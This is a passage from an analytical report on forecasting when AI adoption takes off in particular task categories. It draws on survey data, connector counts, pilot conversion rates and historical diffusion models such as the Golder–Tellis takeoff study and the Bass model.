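| Testing and monitoring tools | Share of agents that firms retest on a fixed set of past cases after each model update |
| Permission systems | Share of agents with their own account, limited rights and a log of their actions |
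| Liability and procurement terms | Weeks from request to signed contract, and whether standard terms settle who pays for errors |

Public counts exist mainly for connectors and software kits. The best-known standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024. A developer writes a small program, called a server, that makes an application such as a calendar or a customer database available to any AI system that supports the protocol. When Anthropic handed the protocol to a new fund within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript kits for building with the protocol. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had added support to their products by then.

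This is fast growth for a year-old standard. The support from Anthropic's rivals may matter more than the counts, because developers can build for a settled standard without worrying that they have chosen the wrong one. The download figure is a poor measure of use, because automated systems often download the same kit again each time they test or rebuild a program. A count of public servers includes hobby projects and leaves out the private servers that firms build for their own systems.

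Totals like these also don't show whether the tools cover the whole job, which is what mattered on corn farms. Suppose jobs of some kind each use eight programs, and each program has an 80% chance of having a usable connector. If the chances are independent, only 17% of those jobs have connectors for every step. If the chance rises to 95%, 66% of them do. The number of fully covered jobs almost quadruples, although the number of connectors grows by less than a fifth. A safety team should therefore choose a task category and check whether each program it depends on has a usable connector.

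Nobody publishes comparable figures for testing, permissions or contracts, but outsiders could collect some. Job advertisements mention the tools applicants should know. Public bodies publish many of their contracts, which show whether suppliers accept liability for an agent's mistakes. Insurance is another possible source. Many factories paid lower fire insurance premiums after they installed group drive, because they no longer needed holes in the walls and floors for shafts and belts. If insurers began to offer ordinary cover for AI agents' work, at prices close to those for human work, that would suggest they had enough data to judge the risk and that one obstacle to adoption was disappearing.

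### Whether tools come before adoption

Tooling is a leading indicator only if tools mature before adoption rises. The Farmall came before tractors spread through the Corn Belt, but many complementary tools came afterwards, because adoption created a market for them. Mechanical corn harvesters needed a tractor to pull them, and by 1940, when more than half of Iowa farms had tractors, only about 10% had a mechanical corn harvester. Counts of some AI tools have the same weakness. For example, the files of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents appear only once somebody is using an agent, so counting them measures adoption itself.

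Suppliers can also create complements to sell the technology. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering work for free. AI developers now send their engineers to large customers for much the same purpose. A rise in such work is a useful sign because it shows where suppliers expect to sell, but their expectations can be wrong.

A proper test of the indicator could follow Gross's comparison of wheat and corn counties. Researchers could find pairs of similar task categories in which good connectors arrived at different times, and see whether the AI share rose sooner in the category that got them first. The main difficulty is that developers build connectors first where they already expect demand. The test would be cleaner if the connectors resulted from an outside event, such as a software company opening its product to AI agents for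 reasons unrelated to its customers' plans. Nobody can run this test until monthly figures for the AI share are available.

Even if tools come before adoption, the lead time may be very short. ChatGPT's simple chat window was arguably decisive in its rise, but its user numbers surged within days of release, and only people inside OpenAI could have predicted that.

AI may also shorten the wait by building the tools that its adoption depends on. A connector is mostly ordinary code, and the test on Ruby on Rails suggests that such code is becoming very easy to produce. Suppose a firm needs twelve months to prepare for AI agents: six to build software, two for testing and four for contracts and approvals. If AI cuts the building time by 90% and the testing time by half, the total falls to 5.6 months, with contracts and approvals taking up more than two-thirds of it.

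This would weaken the indicators that are easiest to count. If firms can produce connectors in days, their number will rise at about the same time as adoption and give hardly any warning. Slower complements would then be more informative, especially permission rules, liability terms and the redesign of jobs. AI can draft a contract quickly, but the other side still has to agree to it. AT&T likewise needed regulators to approve new prices and millions of customers to learn to dial.

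### The dispute over slow and fast diffusion

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI methods, the products built with them, and the adoption of those products each advance at their own pace. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, and better models do little to speed up that change. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They use factory electrification as a precedent and expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

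They also anticipate the objection that people have taken up chatbots unusually fast. They point out that early surveys found many users but few hours of use. US surveys still showed a wide gap between the two in 2026.

Scott Alexander and co-authors, some of whom had written the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that individuals often don't wait for their institutions, as when doctors consult chatbots about patients. People who expect fast diffusion also say that software has no equivalent of the old factory building, because a firm can start using a new model on the day of its release, through an account it already has. And an AI system that can learn a job the way a new employee does may fit into existing work without a redesign.

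In a survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is not good evidence about diffusion, because the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. It mostly shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues interpret the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, which would make the gap a forecast of extremely slow diffusion.

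Data on actual use support the fast view more strongly. In computer and mathematical occupations, the odds of an hour of work being AI-assisted have been doubling every 8 to 22 months, depending on the period measured. The fairest comparison is with the early spread of factory motors, whose odds doubled every 44 months when their share was similarly low. AI is therefore spreading at least twice as fast in these occupations, and perhaps five times as fast. But an AI-assisted hour may involve no reorganisation, just as factories could use a large motor to turn the old shafts without reorganising.

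Probably only some of the delays behind the historical lags apply to AI. Firms don't have to wait for buildings to wear out or for utilities to lay cables to their door, but they still have to decide who checks the work, who is responsible for errors and what their staff should do instead. If a task category needs few such decisions, historical lags are a poor guide, and firms could plausibly switch to AI within months. A delay of several years wouldn't be surprising for tasks that need many, even with excellent models.

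AI research inside the leading developers may be the category with the fewest outside obstacles to adoption. A developer can connect its models to its own code, set its own permissions and change its researchers' jobs without negotiating with a customer or a regulator. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reassess their plans if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. Outsiders would have trouble seeing that shift coming, because the developer's connectors, permission rules and staffing plans are internal, as AT&T's plans were in 1917.

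## From pilot projects to routine use

Firms usually test AI in small pilot projects before they rely on it. *Pilot-to-production conversion* is the share of these pilots that become part of routine work within a stated time. A rise in this share could be an early warning that adoption is about to increase. It would also suggest that the connectors, permissions and contracts that a task category had lacked are now in place. Published figures often omit the time period, and some are unclear about which projects they count. This is partly why the best-known estimates of how many AI projects fail range from under half to 95%.

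### How a 40% conversion rate can look like 10%

Firms adopt AI in stages. They consider it for some kind of work, try it, put it into production (use it for real work) and may end up using it every day. Fewer firms reach each stage than the one before, so a conversion rate means little unless we know which two stages it compares. The rate also depends on how long the pilots have had to finish.

Suppose that firms have started 100 pilots by the end of March, 200 by the end of June and 400 by the end of September, and that 40% of pilots go into production six months after they begin. At the end of September, 40 of the first 100 pilots are in production. Dividing those 40 by all 400 pilots gives a conversion rate of 10%, because the other 300 haven't had time to finish. Dividing by only the 300 that are still running gives 13%, which is hardly better. In general, when the number of pilots grows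 steadily,

measured rate = true rate × 2^(−delay / doubling time)

where the delay is the time a pilot takes to reach production and the doubling time is that of the number of pilots started. If pilots took a year to convert instead of six months, the same 40% would look like 2.5%.

The measured rate can also rise because firms stop launching pilots. If they launch none after September, the rate climbs to 20% in December and 40% in March. An observer who saw it quadruple might wrongly predict a surge.

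Analysts can measure the share of pilots that reach production by following all those that began in the same quarter and counting how many are in production after six months. This is accurate but takes six months. A quicker method is to calculate each month what share of the pilots that have lasted three months go into production in their fourth. This lets recent pilots contribute to the estimate before they have all finished.

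Even a correct conversion rate can mislead, because it counts projects rather than the work they do. If a firm runs ten pilots, each with an independent 20% chance of success, it has an 89% chance of putting at least one into production. That one might handle all of the firm's invoices, even if the other nine fail. Conversion can also fall while adoption speeds up. If pilots become cheaper, firms that once started 100 and put 40 into production might try 1,000, including many long shots, and put 100 into production.

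### The claim that 95% of organisations got no return

The most widely repeated figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the NANDA project at MIT. It found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects.

The 95% matches the report's figures for AI tools built for particular tasks. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into production. The failure rate is therefore 95% among all organisations, 92% among those that evaluated a tool, or 75% among those that ran a pilot. Most of the organisations in the 95% had never run a pilot.

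The report also defined success strictly, requiring users or executives to have noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that staff used every day would count as a failure if nobody had noticed such an effect. If the 5% comes from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

General-purpose chatbots moved from pilot to use much more often. About 50% of organisations had piloted them and 40% had put them to use, a conversion rate of 80%. *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories*, an online commentary, nevertheless quotes the report's statement that "very few reach deployment" under a heading that calls ChatGPT and Copilot failures.

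Other surveys show how much the answer depends on what counts as a return. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and 89% reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over three years, though that total includes firms that didn't use AI. In the UK government's 2025 survey, published as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), 75% of the businesses using AI said it had made their workforce more productive, but only 12% had seen revenue rise. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), AI had contributed something to earnings at 37% of organisations, but only about 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to it and called its impact significant. A strict enough definition of a return will produce a figure close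 to NANDA's in almost any sample.

Surveys of abandoned projects are also affected by timing. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies were abandoning most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier, and the average company had scrapped 46% of its trial projects. Firms started many trials after ChatGPT appeared and needed time to give up on the bad ones, so abandonment would have risen for a while even if each trial's chance of success had stayed the same. Scrapping 46% of trials also leaves up to 54% that could have reached production, which is a high rate for experiments with a new technology.

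### AI agents in production in 2026

McKinsey's survey has the newest data on how far organisations have moved from trying AI agents to scaling them. In May and June 2026, its 1,719 respondents described their organisations' use of agents as none, experimenting, piloting or scaling. The table combines experimenting and piloting.

| Use of AI agents | Large organisations, 2025 | Large organisations, 2026 | Smaller organisations, 2025 | Smaller organisations, 2026 |
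|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |

Few large organisations (those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion) took up agents for the first time during the year, but many seem to have moved from trials to wider use. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points, which equals about 30% of those that had been in the trial stages and gives a rough conversion rate for one year. The same calculation gives a rate near zero for smaller organisations, but some of them moved from experimenting to piloting, so their conversions may come later.

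This is one of the few published signs of pilots moving into production on a large scale. The calculation is rough because the survey doesn't follow the same organisations from year to year and respondents decide for themselves what counts as scaling. An organisation also counts even if it is scaling agents in only one function. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing. Some industries reported higher figures for particular functions, up to 31% for software engineering at technology companies.

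A tool can also reach production without being used routinely. Allen reports that 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it every day. Both figures had grown by nearly a third in a year, so the share of users who used it daily stayed at about 29%. There is no sign that the typical user had come to rely on it more.

British firms show a similar pattern. According to the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The average number of AI technologies used by each of these adopters rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. Just 10% of adopters said they used AI extensively, which is 3.5% of all businesses of that size.

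### Why surveys of AI adoption disagree

The main American measures of AI adoption now differ widely. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census Bureau's survey up to October 2026, when 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The share was between 21% and 24% in each size class below 50 employees. Since 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, the rate for all firms must be about 23%.

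Ramp, which provides company payment cards and expense software, puts AI adoption at 55.9% in September 2026. According to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for any AI product during the month. Its data come from the transactions of more than 85,000 of its customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of all businesses, which is an overstatement because Ramp's customers may not resemble other firms. The article also notes that the data exclude free tools and AI features inside other software, and don't measure how much businesses use what they buy. Some of these gaps make Ramp's figure too low, but the figure can also overstate use, because a business that pays for a subscription it has forgotten still counts as an adopter.

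The Census survey asks about use in the previous two weeks, so it comes closer to measuring real activity. But its wording has changed twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". To illustrate the difficulty, Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, contrasts a firm that needs AI to make what it sells with one that uses it only for customer service. The old question was meant for the first firm. By that measure, adoption rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

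The new question covers "any of its business functions", and the reported rate nearly doubled as soon as it was introduced. The jump varied too much between industries for a simple correction to join the two series. Allen found increases of 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. On 19 October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was the new name for AI. The new wording may well change how some respondents answer.

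The break also makes it impossible to tell whether an apparent decline in 2025 was real. In September of that year, a chart from the investment firm Apollo showed AI use at large firms falling from about 14% to 12%, which seemed to indicate that adoption had peaked. Only about 440 of the survey's roughly 20,000 replies come from firms of that size, so a single survey's estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The question changed two months later. Under the new wording, use at large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to over 40% in October, so any decline didn't last.

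Four UK surveys show AI adoption growing, but they differ on how common it is and how fast it is rising. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of businesses in the government's annual survey used AI in early 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. The British Chambers of Commerce, a business association, found 54%, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). The last column of the table converts each rise into a doubling time for the odds of adoption.

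| UK survey | Earlier share of firms | Latest share of firms | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's annual survey | 16% (early 2025) | 32% (early 2026) | 9 months |
| British Chambers of Commerce | 35% (2025) | 54% (2026) | 11 months |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 61% (February–April 2025) | 71% (November 2025–January 2026) | 14 months |
| ONS | 12% (September 2023) | 35% (June 2026) | 17 months |

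Yotzov and colleagues' 71% is twice the ONS figure, although both surveys cover firms with at least ten employees. They also list nearly the same technologies, so the wording of the question can't explain much of the gap. A more likely cause is the difference in who answers. More than 90% of the respondents to the executive survey were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who might know about uses that the person filling in an official form does not. Executives who agree to join a monthly panel may also run more modern firms than those who don't.

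A forecaster should therefore never compare an adoption level from one survey series with a later one from another. Someone who took the ONS figure for late 2023 and the Chambers' figure for 2026 would see a rise from 12% to 54% and conclude that a flip had occurred. Changes within one series are safer to use, and even the fastest of these implies that adoption takes well over two years to rise from 10% to 50%. All four surveys count firms that use AI at all, so adoption for a single category of task could be rising much faster.

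### Firms' plans as a forecast

In early 2025, firms' stated plans correctly predicted AI adoption over the next six months, but they have been a less reliable leading indicator over a longer period. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the use that firms expected in the Census survey with actual use six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then faster, and recently close to expectations. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that at the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

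The authors suggest that firms may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, though they want a longer series before concluding this. But the latest successful forecast was easy to make. At the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI. Adoption under the old question had risen by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September. A forecaster who ignored firms' plans and extended that trend would have predicted 20% by adding points or 23% by compounding, so the plans added little to the forecast.

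Firms' plans matter most when AI adoption is about to depart from its trend, but they have predicted such changes poorly. Firms in finance and professional services underestimated how much their AI use would grow by the second quarter of 2026. Finance had been among the fastest-growing industries the year before.

The UK government's survey shows even more clearly how stated plans can fail to predict adoption. In early 2025, 16% of businesses used AI, 5% planned to adopt it at some point and 80% did neither. Only about a third of those planning to adopt it felt ready to go ahead. A year later, 32% of businesses used AI. Even if every business with plans had adopted AI and no user had given it up, at least 11 of the 16 extra percentage points would have come from businesses that had reported no plans. An alarm based on stated plans would have missed more than two-thirds of the rise.

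Imitation could explain this, because a firm with no plans to adopt AI may decide to when its rivals do. In interviews that accompanied the 2025 survey, many users said they had adopted AI to stay competitive, and users tended to believe that most businesses already had it, when only about one in six did. If so, plans would be least reliable when adoption by some firms leads others to adopt, which is the situation that matters here.

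Tracking which businesses are considering AI might give more warning than tracking which ones plan to adopt it. In the same survey, 71% of users said they had considered AI for about a year before they deployed it. If that is accurate, many of the businesses that adopted by early 2026 were already considering AI when they told interviewers they had no plans. But the survey asked for answers to the nearest year, and the published answers begin at one year, so the 71% could include firms that decided within weeks.

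Executives also seem to underestimate how much AI adoption will grow over longer periods. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in the four countries used AI and 75% expected to use it within three years. At that pace, the odds of adoption would take seven years to double, compared with 14 months in the UK data from the same study. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that, in the same survey answers, firms expected to use more of every kind of AI except text generation with language models. Only 41% of firms used that at the time, so it seems unlikely to have reached its limit. According to Yotzov and colleagues, the same executives predict their own sales and employment well a year ahead, but they have far more experience with those than with AI, which changes every few months.

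Firms' plans to adopt AI can easily look like a tipping point, as a 2024 survey of finance chiefs by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks shows. *AI automation in the workplace is about to reach a major tipping point* (Ma, 2024) reported that 54% of the firms planning to automate tasks expected to use AI to do so within a year, up from 37% in the year before. But only 60% of firms planned to automate anything, so that group is about 32% of all firms. If the 37% likewise refers to the 59% of firms that had already automated tasks, the earlier figure is about 22%. The plans therefore implied a rise of about ten percentage points in a year, with the odds of a firm automating with AI doubling about every 15 months.

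Other surveys can't be used to check whether those firms followed through, because their estimates of AI use differ too much. The Census Bureau's old question put AI use at 10% in September 2025, far below what the plans implied. The executive survey put it at 78% of US firms two months later, above what they implied. A fair test would require asking the same firms the same question a year later.

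Survey respondents can also overestimate the effects of AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only about half that share reported a reduction. Safety teams should probably discount expected job cuts heavily as a sign of how much work firms will hand to AI.

### Which data could show a single task category moving

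A data series can warn of a flip only if it is detailed enough to distinguish one kind of work from another and appears before the flip is over. Each available series meets at most one of these conditions.

| Series | How often | Delay before publication | Finest useful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's regular survey | Every two weeks | 4 days | Industry or firm size |
| Census Bureau's AI supplement | Once, November 2025 to February 2026 | 3 months | Business functions and workers' tasks |
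| Ramp's payment data | Monthly | Under 3 weeks | Industry, firm size or AI supplier |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Twice a year from 2026 | About a month for the first results | Type of AI technology |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Yearly | 11 weeks | Business function within an industry |
| UK government's survey | Yearly | 6 months | Industry or business area |

Survey results can be well out of date by the time they are published. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses between January and April and was published on 29 October. It put adoption at 32%, but if adoption kept growing at the same pace, it had reached about 47% by publication. If the odds of adoption in a task category doubled every two months, a survey that measured 5% adoption halfway through its interviews and was published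 eight months later would appear two weeks before adoption reached 50%.

Ramp's data are timely enough, but a payment to Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't show whether the buyer wanted help with code, contracts or customer emails. The business functions in McKinsey's survey are closer to task categories, though "marketing and sales" still covers dozens of them. The survey is also annual, so a sudden shift to routine use could begin and end between two editions.

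The Census Bureau's supplement came closest to what safety teams need. As *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes, it covered which business functions used AI and which tasks workers used it for, in a nationally representative sample. But the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) dates the results to 7 May, almost six months after the first firms answered. A single survey round also can't show change.

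The Census survey has no question about AI use in a particular kind of work, such as whether firms that translated manuals in the past two weeks did so mainly with AI. If the Census Bureau included such a question in each round and published the results as promptly as the main ones, outsiders could watch AI use take off in that kind of work. The sample is large enough, since the survey receives about 20,000 replies every two weeks. Even a kind of work that only one firm in 50 does would yield about 400 replies, roughly enough to distinguish a rise from 5% to 10% of those firms from chance. AI companies could see the rise sooner in their own usage records, which outsiders can't see.

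A survey like this would still miss work that very few firms do, such as developing the most advanced AI models.

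## How well sudden adoption has been predicted in other markets

Even with monthly figures for a task category, someone would still have to forecast AI adoption. Researchers have tried three forecasting methods on other products, from dishwashers to electric cars. Hazard models estimate the chance that sales will take off in each year. Curve-fitting matches a growth curve to early sales and extends it. A newer method, borrowed from ecology and climate science, checks whether a market is taking longer to return to normal after shocks. Hazard models have dated the takeoff of household goods to within a year or two on average. The other two methods have weaker records. Early sales are a very poor guide to where adoption will level off, and slow recovery has mostly been studied in hindsight, in markets that had already begun to change.

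### The chance of takeoff in each year

*Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) was the first study of when new household durables take off. Sales usually stayed low for years and then jumped, by more than 400% on average. The managers Golder and Tellis talked to knew little about this pattern and tended to forecast linear growth.

A jump in sales can be hard to tell from noise. If a firm sells 500 machines one year and 1,500 the next, sales have grown by 200%, but a single large order might explain it. Growth of 60% on a base of 200,000 machines is much stronger evidence. Golder and Tellis therefore defined takeoff as the first year in which a product's growth crosses a threshold that depends on the base. This rule identified the takeoff correctly in over 90% of their product categories.

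To predict takeoffs, they used a hazard model. A common form is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is roughly the chance that a product takes off in year t if it hasn't already. The baseline chance for a product of that age is h₀(t). Each x is a measurement, such as the product's price or market penetration, and each b sets how strongly that measurement raises or lowers the chance. The predicted date is the first year by which takeoff is more likely than not.

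Suppose the chance of takeoff is 5% in the first year and rises by five percentage points each year. The chance that the product still hasn't taken off is 95% after one year, 86% after two, 73% after three, 58% after four and 44% after five, so the model predicts takeoff in year five. If a price cut doubles the yearly chance of takeoff from the third year on, the chance that the product still hasn't taken off falls to 36% after four years, and the model predicts takeoff in year four instead.

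Sixteen products introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch. By then the price had fallen to 63% of its launch level and market penetration was only 1.7%. Products introduced before the war had taken 18 years. Many products took off when they cost about $1,000, $500 or $100.

These averages are poor warnings by themselves. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) reports that the real price of personal computers fell by about 20% a year from 1974, and that sales took off in 1982. At that rate, the price reached 63% of its launch level in 1976, so a warning set at 63% would have come six years early. The price of language models of a given quality has recently halved about every seven months, so it would fall to 63% within five months of any launch, whether or not a takeoff was near.

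The six-year average doesn't apply everywhere either. *Global Takeoff of New Products* examined 16 products in 31 countries and found that time to takeoff differed greatly between rich and developing countries, and between products for work and products for fun. Takeoff came soonest in Japan and Norway.

### An average error longer than the forecast

Golder and Tellis expected their model's predictions of takeoff to be wrong by an average of 1.9 years when made at a product's launch, and 1.2 years when made one year ahead. The one-year forecasts could still be useful even though their average error is longer than a year, because very different sets of errors can have the same average.

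Suppose the model forecasts takeoff next year for five products. If three take off on schedule, one is two years late and one is four years late, the average error is 1.2 years. It is also 1.2 years if four products are a year late and one is two years late. The first record would make a decent alarm, but every forecast in the second would be wrong. The average also doesn't distinguish alarms that came too soon from takeoffs the model missed. A safety team would want to know how many takeoffs had an alarm early enough to act on, and how many alarms were not followed by a takeoff.

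A team can make up for a large forecast error by starting early. Suppose the errors of forecasts made at launch follow a bell curve, and the team needs one year to prepare. To have a 90% chance of being ready in time, it has to start about four years before the predicted date. If a product's takeoff is predicted for year six, the team has to start in year two and will, on average, be ready three years early. This may be acceptable for a cheap safeguard that will still be useful at takeoff, but not for one that the team must design around a particular AI product.

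With AI, the whole process may take months. If a task category took one year to reach takeoff instead of six, and the error shrank in proportion, a forecast made at launch would be off by about four months on average. But the data on household goods give no reason to assume that it would.

Recognising a takeoff promptly might be more useful than predicting it. A rise in the AI share from 1.7% to 50% takes just under six doublings of the odds, or almost a year if they double every two months. Market penetration and AI share are different quantities, and some takeoffs will level off before 50%, but a year is a long warning in AI. Getting that warning would require monthly data, because yearly sales, which Golder and Tellis used, might not reveal such a takeoff until the flip was nearly over.

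### New competitors as a rival predictor

Price and market penetration were the strongest correlates of takeoff in Golder and Tellis's model. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Take-Off of Product Innovations* (2002), Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus argued that the entry of new firms matters more. New products are usually primitive at first. As competitors enter, they improve the product and adapt it to different buyers, and sales take off because more people want it, whether or not it gets cheaper.

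*What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of 30 consumer and industrial products, from sewing machines to CD players. In every case, the number of competing firms rose before sales took off. Price was a less consistent indicator, since sales of turbojet engines took off even though the engines were becoming more expensive.

Bayus and his colleagues later used the same 30 markets to study how price and entry affect each other. New competitors pushed prices down, but rapidly falling prices discouraged further firms from entering, because there was less profit to make. Once their model included both effects, faster price cuts were associated with later takeoffs. Patent applications grew fastest before the surge in new firms, so the usual order seems to have been patents, then competitors, then sales.

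In their data, the five markets with the highest entry rates were ones where new firms made up more than half of all competitors in an average year, and sales there took off within two to four years of launch. In the seven markets where new firms made up less than 15% of competitors, sales took 15 to 37 years to take off.

Some of this may come from how the entry rate is calculated. In a market's first year every firm is new, so the rate is 100%. If the average includes that year, the year counts for half of the average for CD players, which took off after two years, but only a thirtieth of the average for dishwashers, which took 30 years. A quick takeoff would then produce a high average entry rate even if entry had no effect on sales. Bayus and colleagues also calculated each average over the whole period up to takeoff, and a forecaster wouldn't know when that period would end. The timing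 of the rise in competitors is better evidence, because an observer could have seen the rise before sales took off.

Counts of new AI firms would probably be less informative than counts of appliance makers. A firm that entered the dishwasher business had to build a factory, so its entry showed that it expected substantial sales. But a start-up can build a contract-review tool on another company's model in a few weeks. AI can also reach a task category without a new firm entering, because one general-purpose chatbot can draft contracts, translate manuals and fix code. The entry of large, established suppliers may be a better sign, since they have more to lose from a product that fails. *Creating Growth in New Markets* found that a larger share of big firms shortened the time to takeoff more than any other outside factor.

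### Products that never took off

All 30 markets in those studies eventually succeeded, so the data can't show how often new firms surged into a market that then stayed small.

Suppose 20 of every 100 new products take off, and new firms rush into all 20 of those markets beforehand. If firms also rush into 30% of the other 80 markets, there will be 44 surges of entry. An alarm based on these surges would be false 24 times out of 44, or more than half the time. A researcher who studied only the products that took off would miss all 24 false alarms.

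Bayus and colleagues answer that their sample includes products that once looked like failures. An observer in 1925 would have considered the electric vacuum cleaner a failure, since it had been on sale since 1911 and didn't take off until 1934. Slow successes like this help because they add many years without a takeoff. But they may differ from real failures, for example in how many firms stayed in the market. A statistical correction for selection found no significant bias, but it compared different groups of successful products, so it couldn't show what the failures looked like.

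Whirlpool's experience with the takeoff model has the same limitation. The company used it for the Personal Valet, a home appliance meant to replace some trips to the dry cleaner. Lilien, Roberts and Shankar (2011), in *Effective Marketing Science Applications*, report that Whirlpool would have stopped marketing the product without the modeling project. They call the product a success, but the decision to keep selling it doesn't show that sales took off when the model predicted. They also chose their cases from the finalists for a prize for useful marketing models, and a firm that kept selling a failing product because of a takeoff model is unlikely to have entered.

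If successful products typically sell little for six years, as the model suggests, weak early use of an AI technology is poor evidence that it has failed. It isn't evidence of a coming takeoff either, because failed products also sell little.

### Fitting a curve to early data

A forecaster can also fit an S-curve to the adoption figures so far and extend it. The difficulty, as an earlier example showed, is that early figures may not reveal the ceiling, K. On a logistic curve with a ceiling, the growth rate at share *s* is

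(ds/dt) / s = k(1 − s/K)

When adoption is far below its ceiling, s/K is close to zero and growth is almost exactly k, whatever the ceiling is. Even when adoption reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the ceiling has slowed growth by only 10%. A forecaster would have to detect that small slowdown in noisy data and be sure that nothing else had caused it.

The table shows two such curves for the AI share of a task category, one levelling off at 90% and the other at 30%. The ratio of adoption so far to adoption still to come doubles every 3 months on the first curve and every 2.7 months on the second.

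| Month | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 12 | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| 15 | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| 18 | 37.6% | 22.9% |
| 24 | 66.8% | 28.1% |

For nine months, the curves are too close to distinguish with any realistic survey. At twelve months, they still differ by only 1.3 percentage points, and a survey with 400 relevant replies has a margin of error of more than three points. The difference becomes clear at about 15 months, after the lower curve has passed its midpoint and only six months before the upper curve reaches 50%.

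Real data show much the same pattern as this example. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) examined how estimates of the Bass model, which combines imitation with outside influence, change as new data arrive. The estimated market size was often close to the number of people who had already adopted. Across twelve innovations, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated market size rose by about 5% and the estimated strength of imitation fell by about 10%. If that relationship held over a longer period, the estimated market size would rise by more than 40% each time adoption doubled.

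The estimates also drifted in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, so a wrong model isn't the only cause. Early data contain too little information to determine the market size and the two rates of influence together. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimates put the market size up to 20% too low and the strength of imitation up to 30% too high. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible made the estimates drift more for six innovations.

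These errors could falsely reassure a safety team. If the true ceiling is 60% and the estimate is 20% too low, the fitted curve levels off at 48% and predicts that AI will never do most of the work. Adding 20% to every estimate wouldn't reliably fix this. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates drift in opposite directions depending on which way the adoption curve is skewed, which is also hard to know early.

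Fitted curves are still useful over short periods. In the table, a forecaster at month nine who chose the wrong curve would be off by 1.3 points three months later, but by almost 15 points nine months later. It is safer to plan for several ceilings and base them on outside evidence, such as the share of the work that AI does more cheaply after the firm pays for checking and errors.

### Slower recovery from shocks

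Another method looks for signs of an approaching tipping point in the small ups and downs around a trend. Suppose petrol becomes expensive for a week and some drivers look at electric cars. If petrol cars are clearly the better choice for most people, interest in electric cars should soon return to normal. As that advantage shrinks, buyers have less reason to go back to petrol, so the return takes longer. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*. Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) explains that it can occur in ecosystems and the climate before a tipping point, and that attempts to find such signals before economic shocks have had mixed success.

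The simplest model of it is a first-order autoregression:

x(t+1) = α·x(t) + ε(t)

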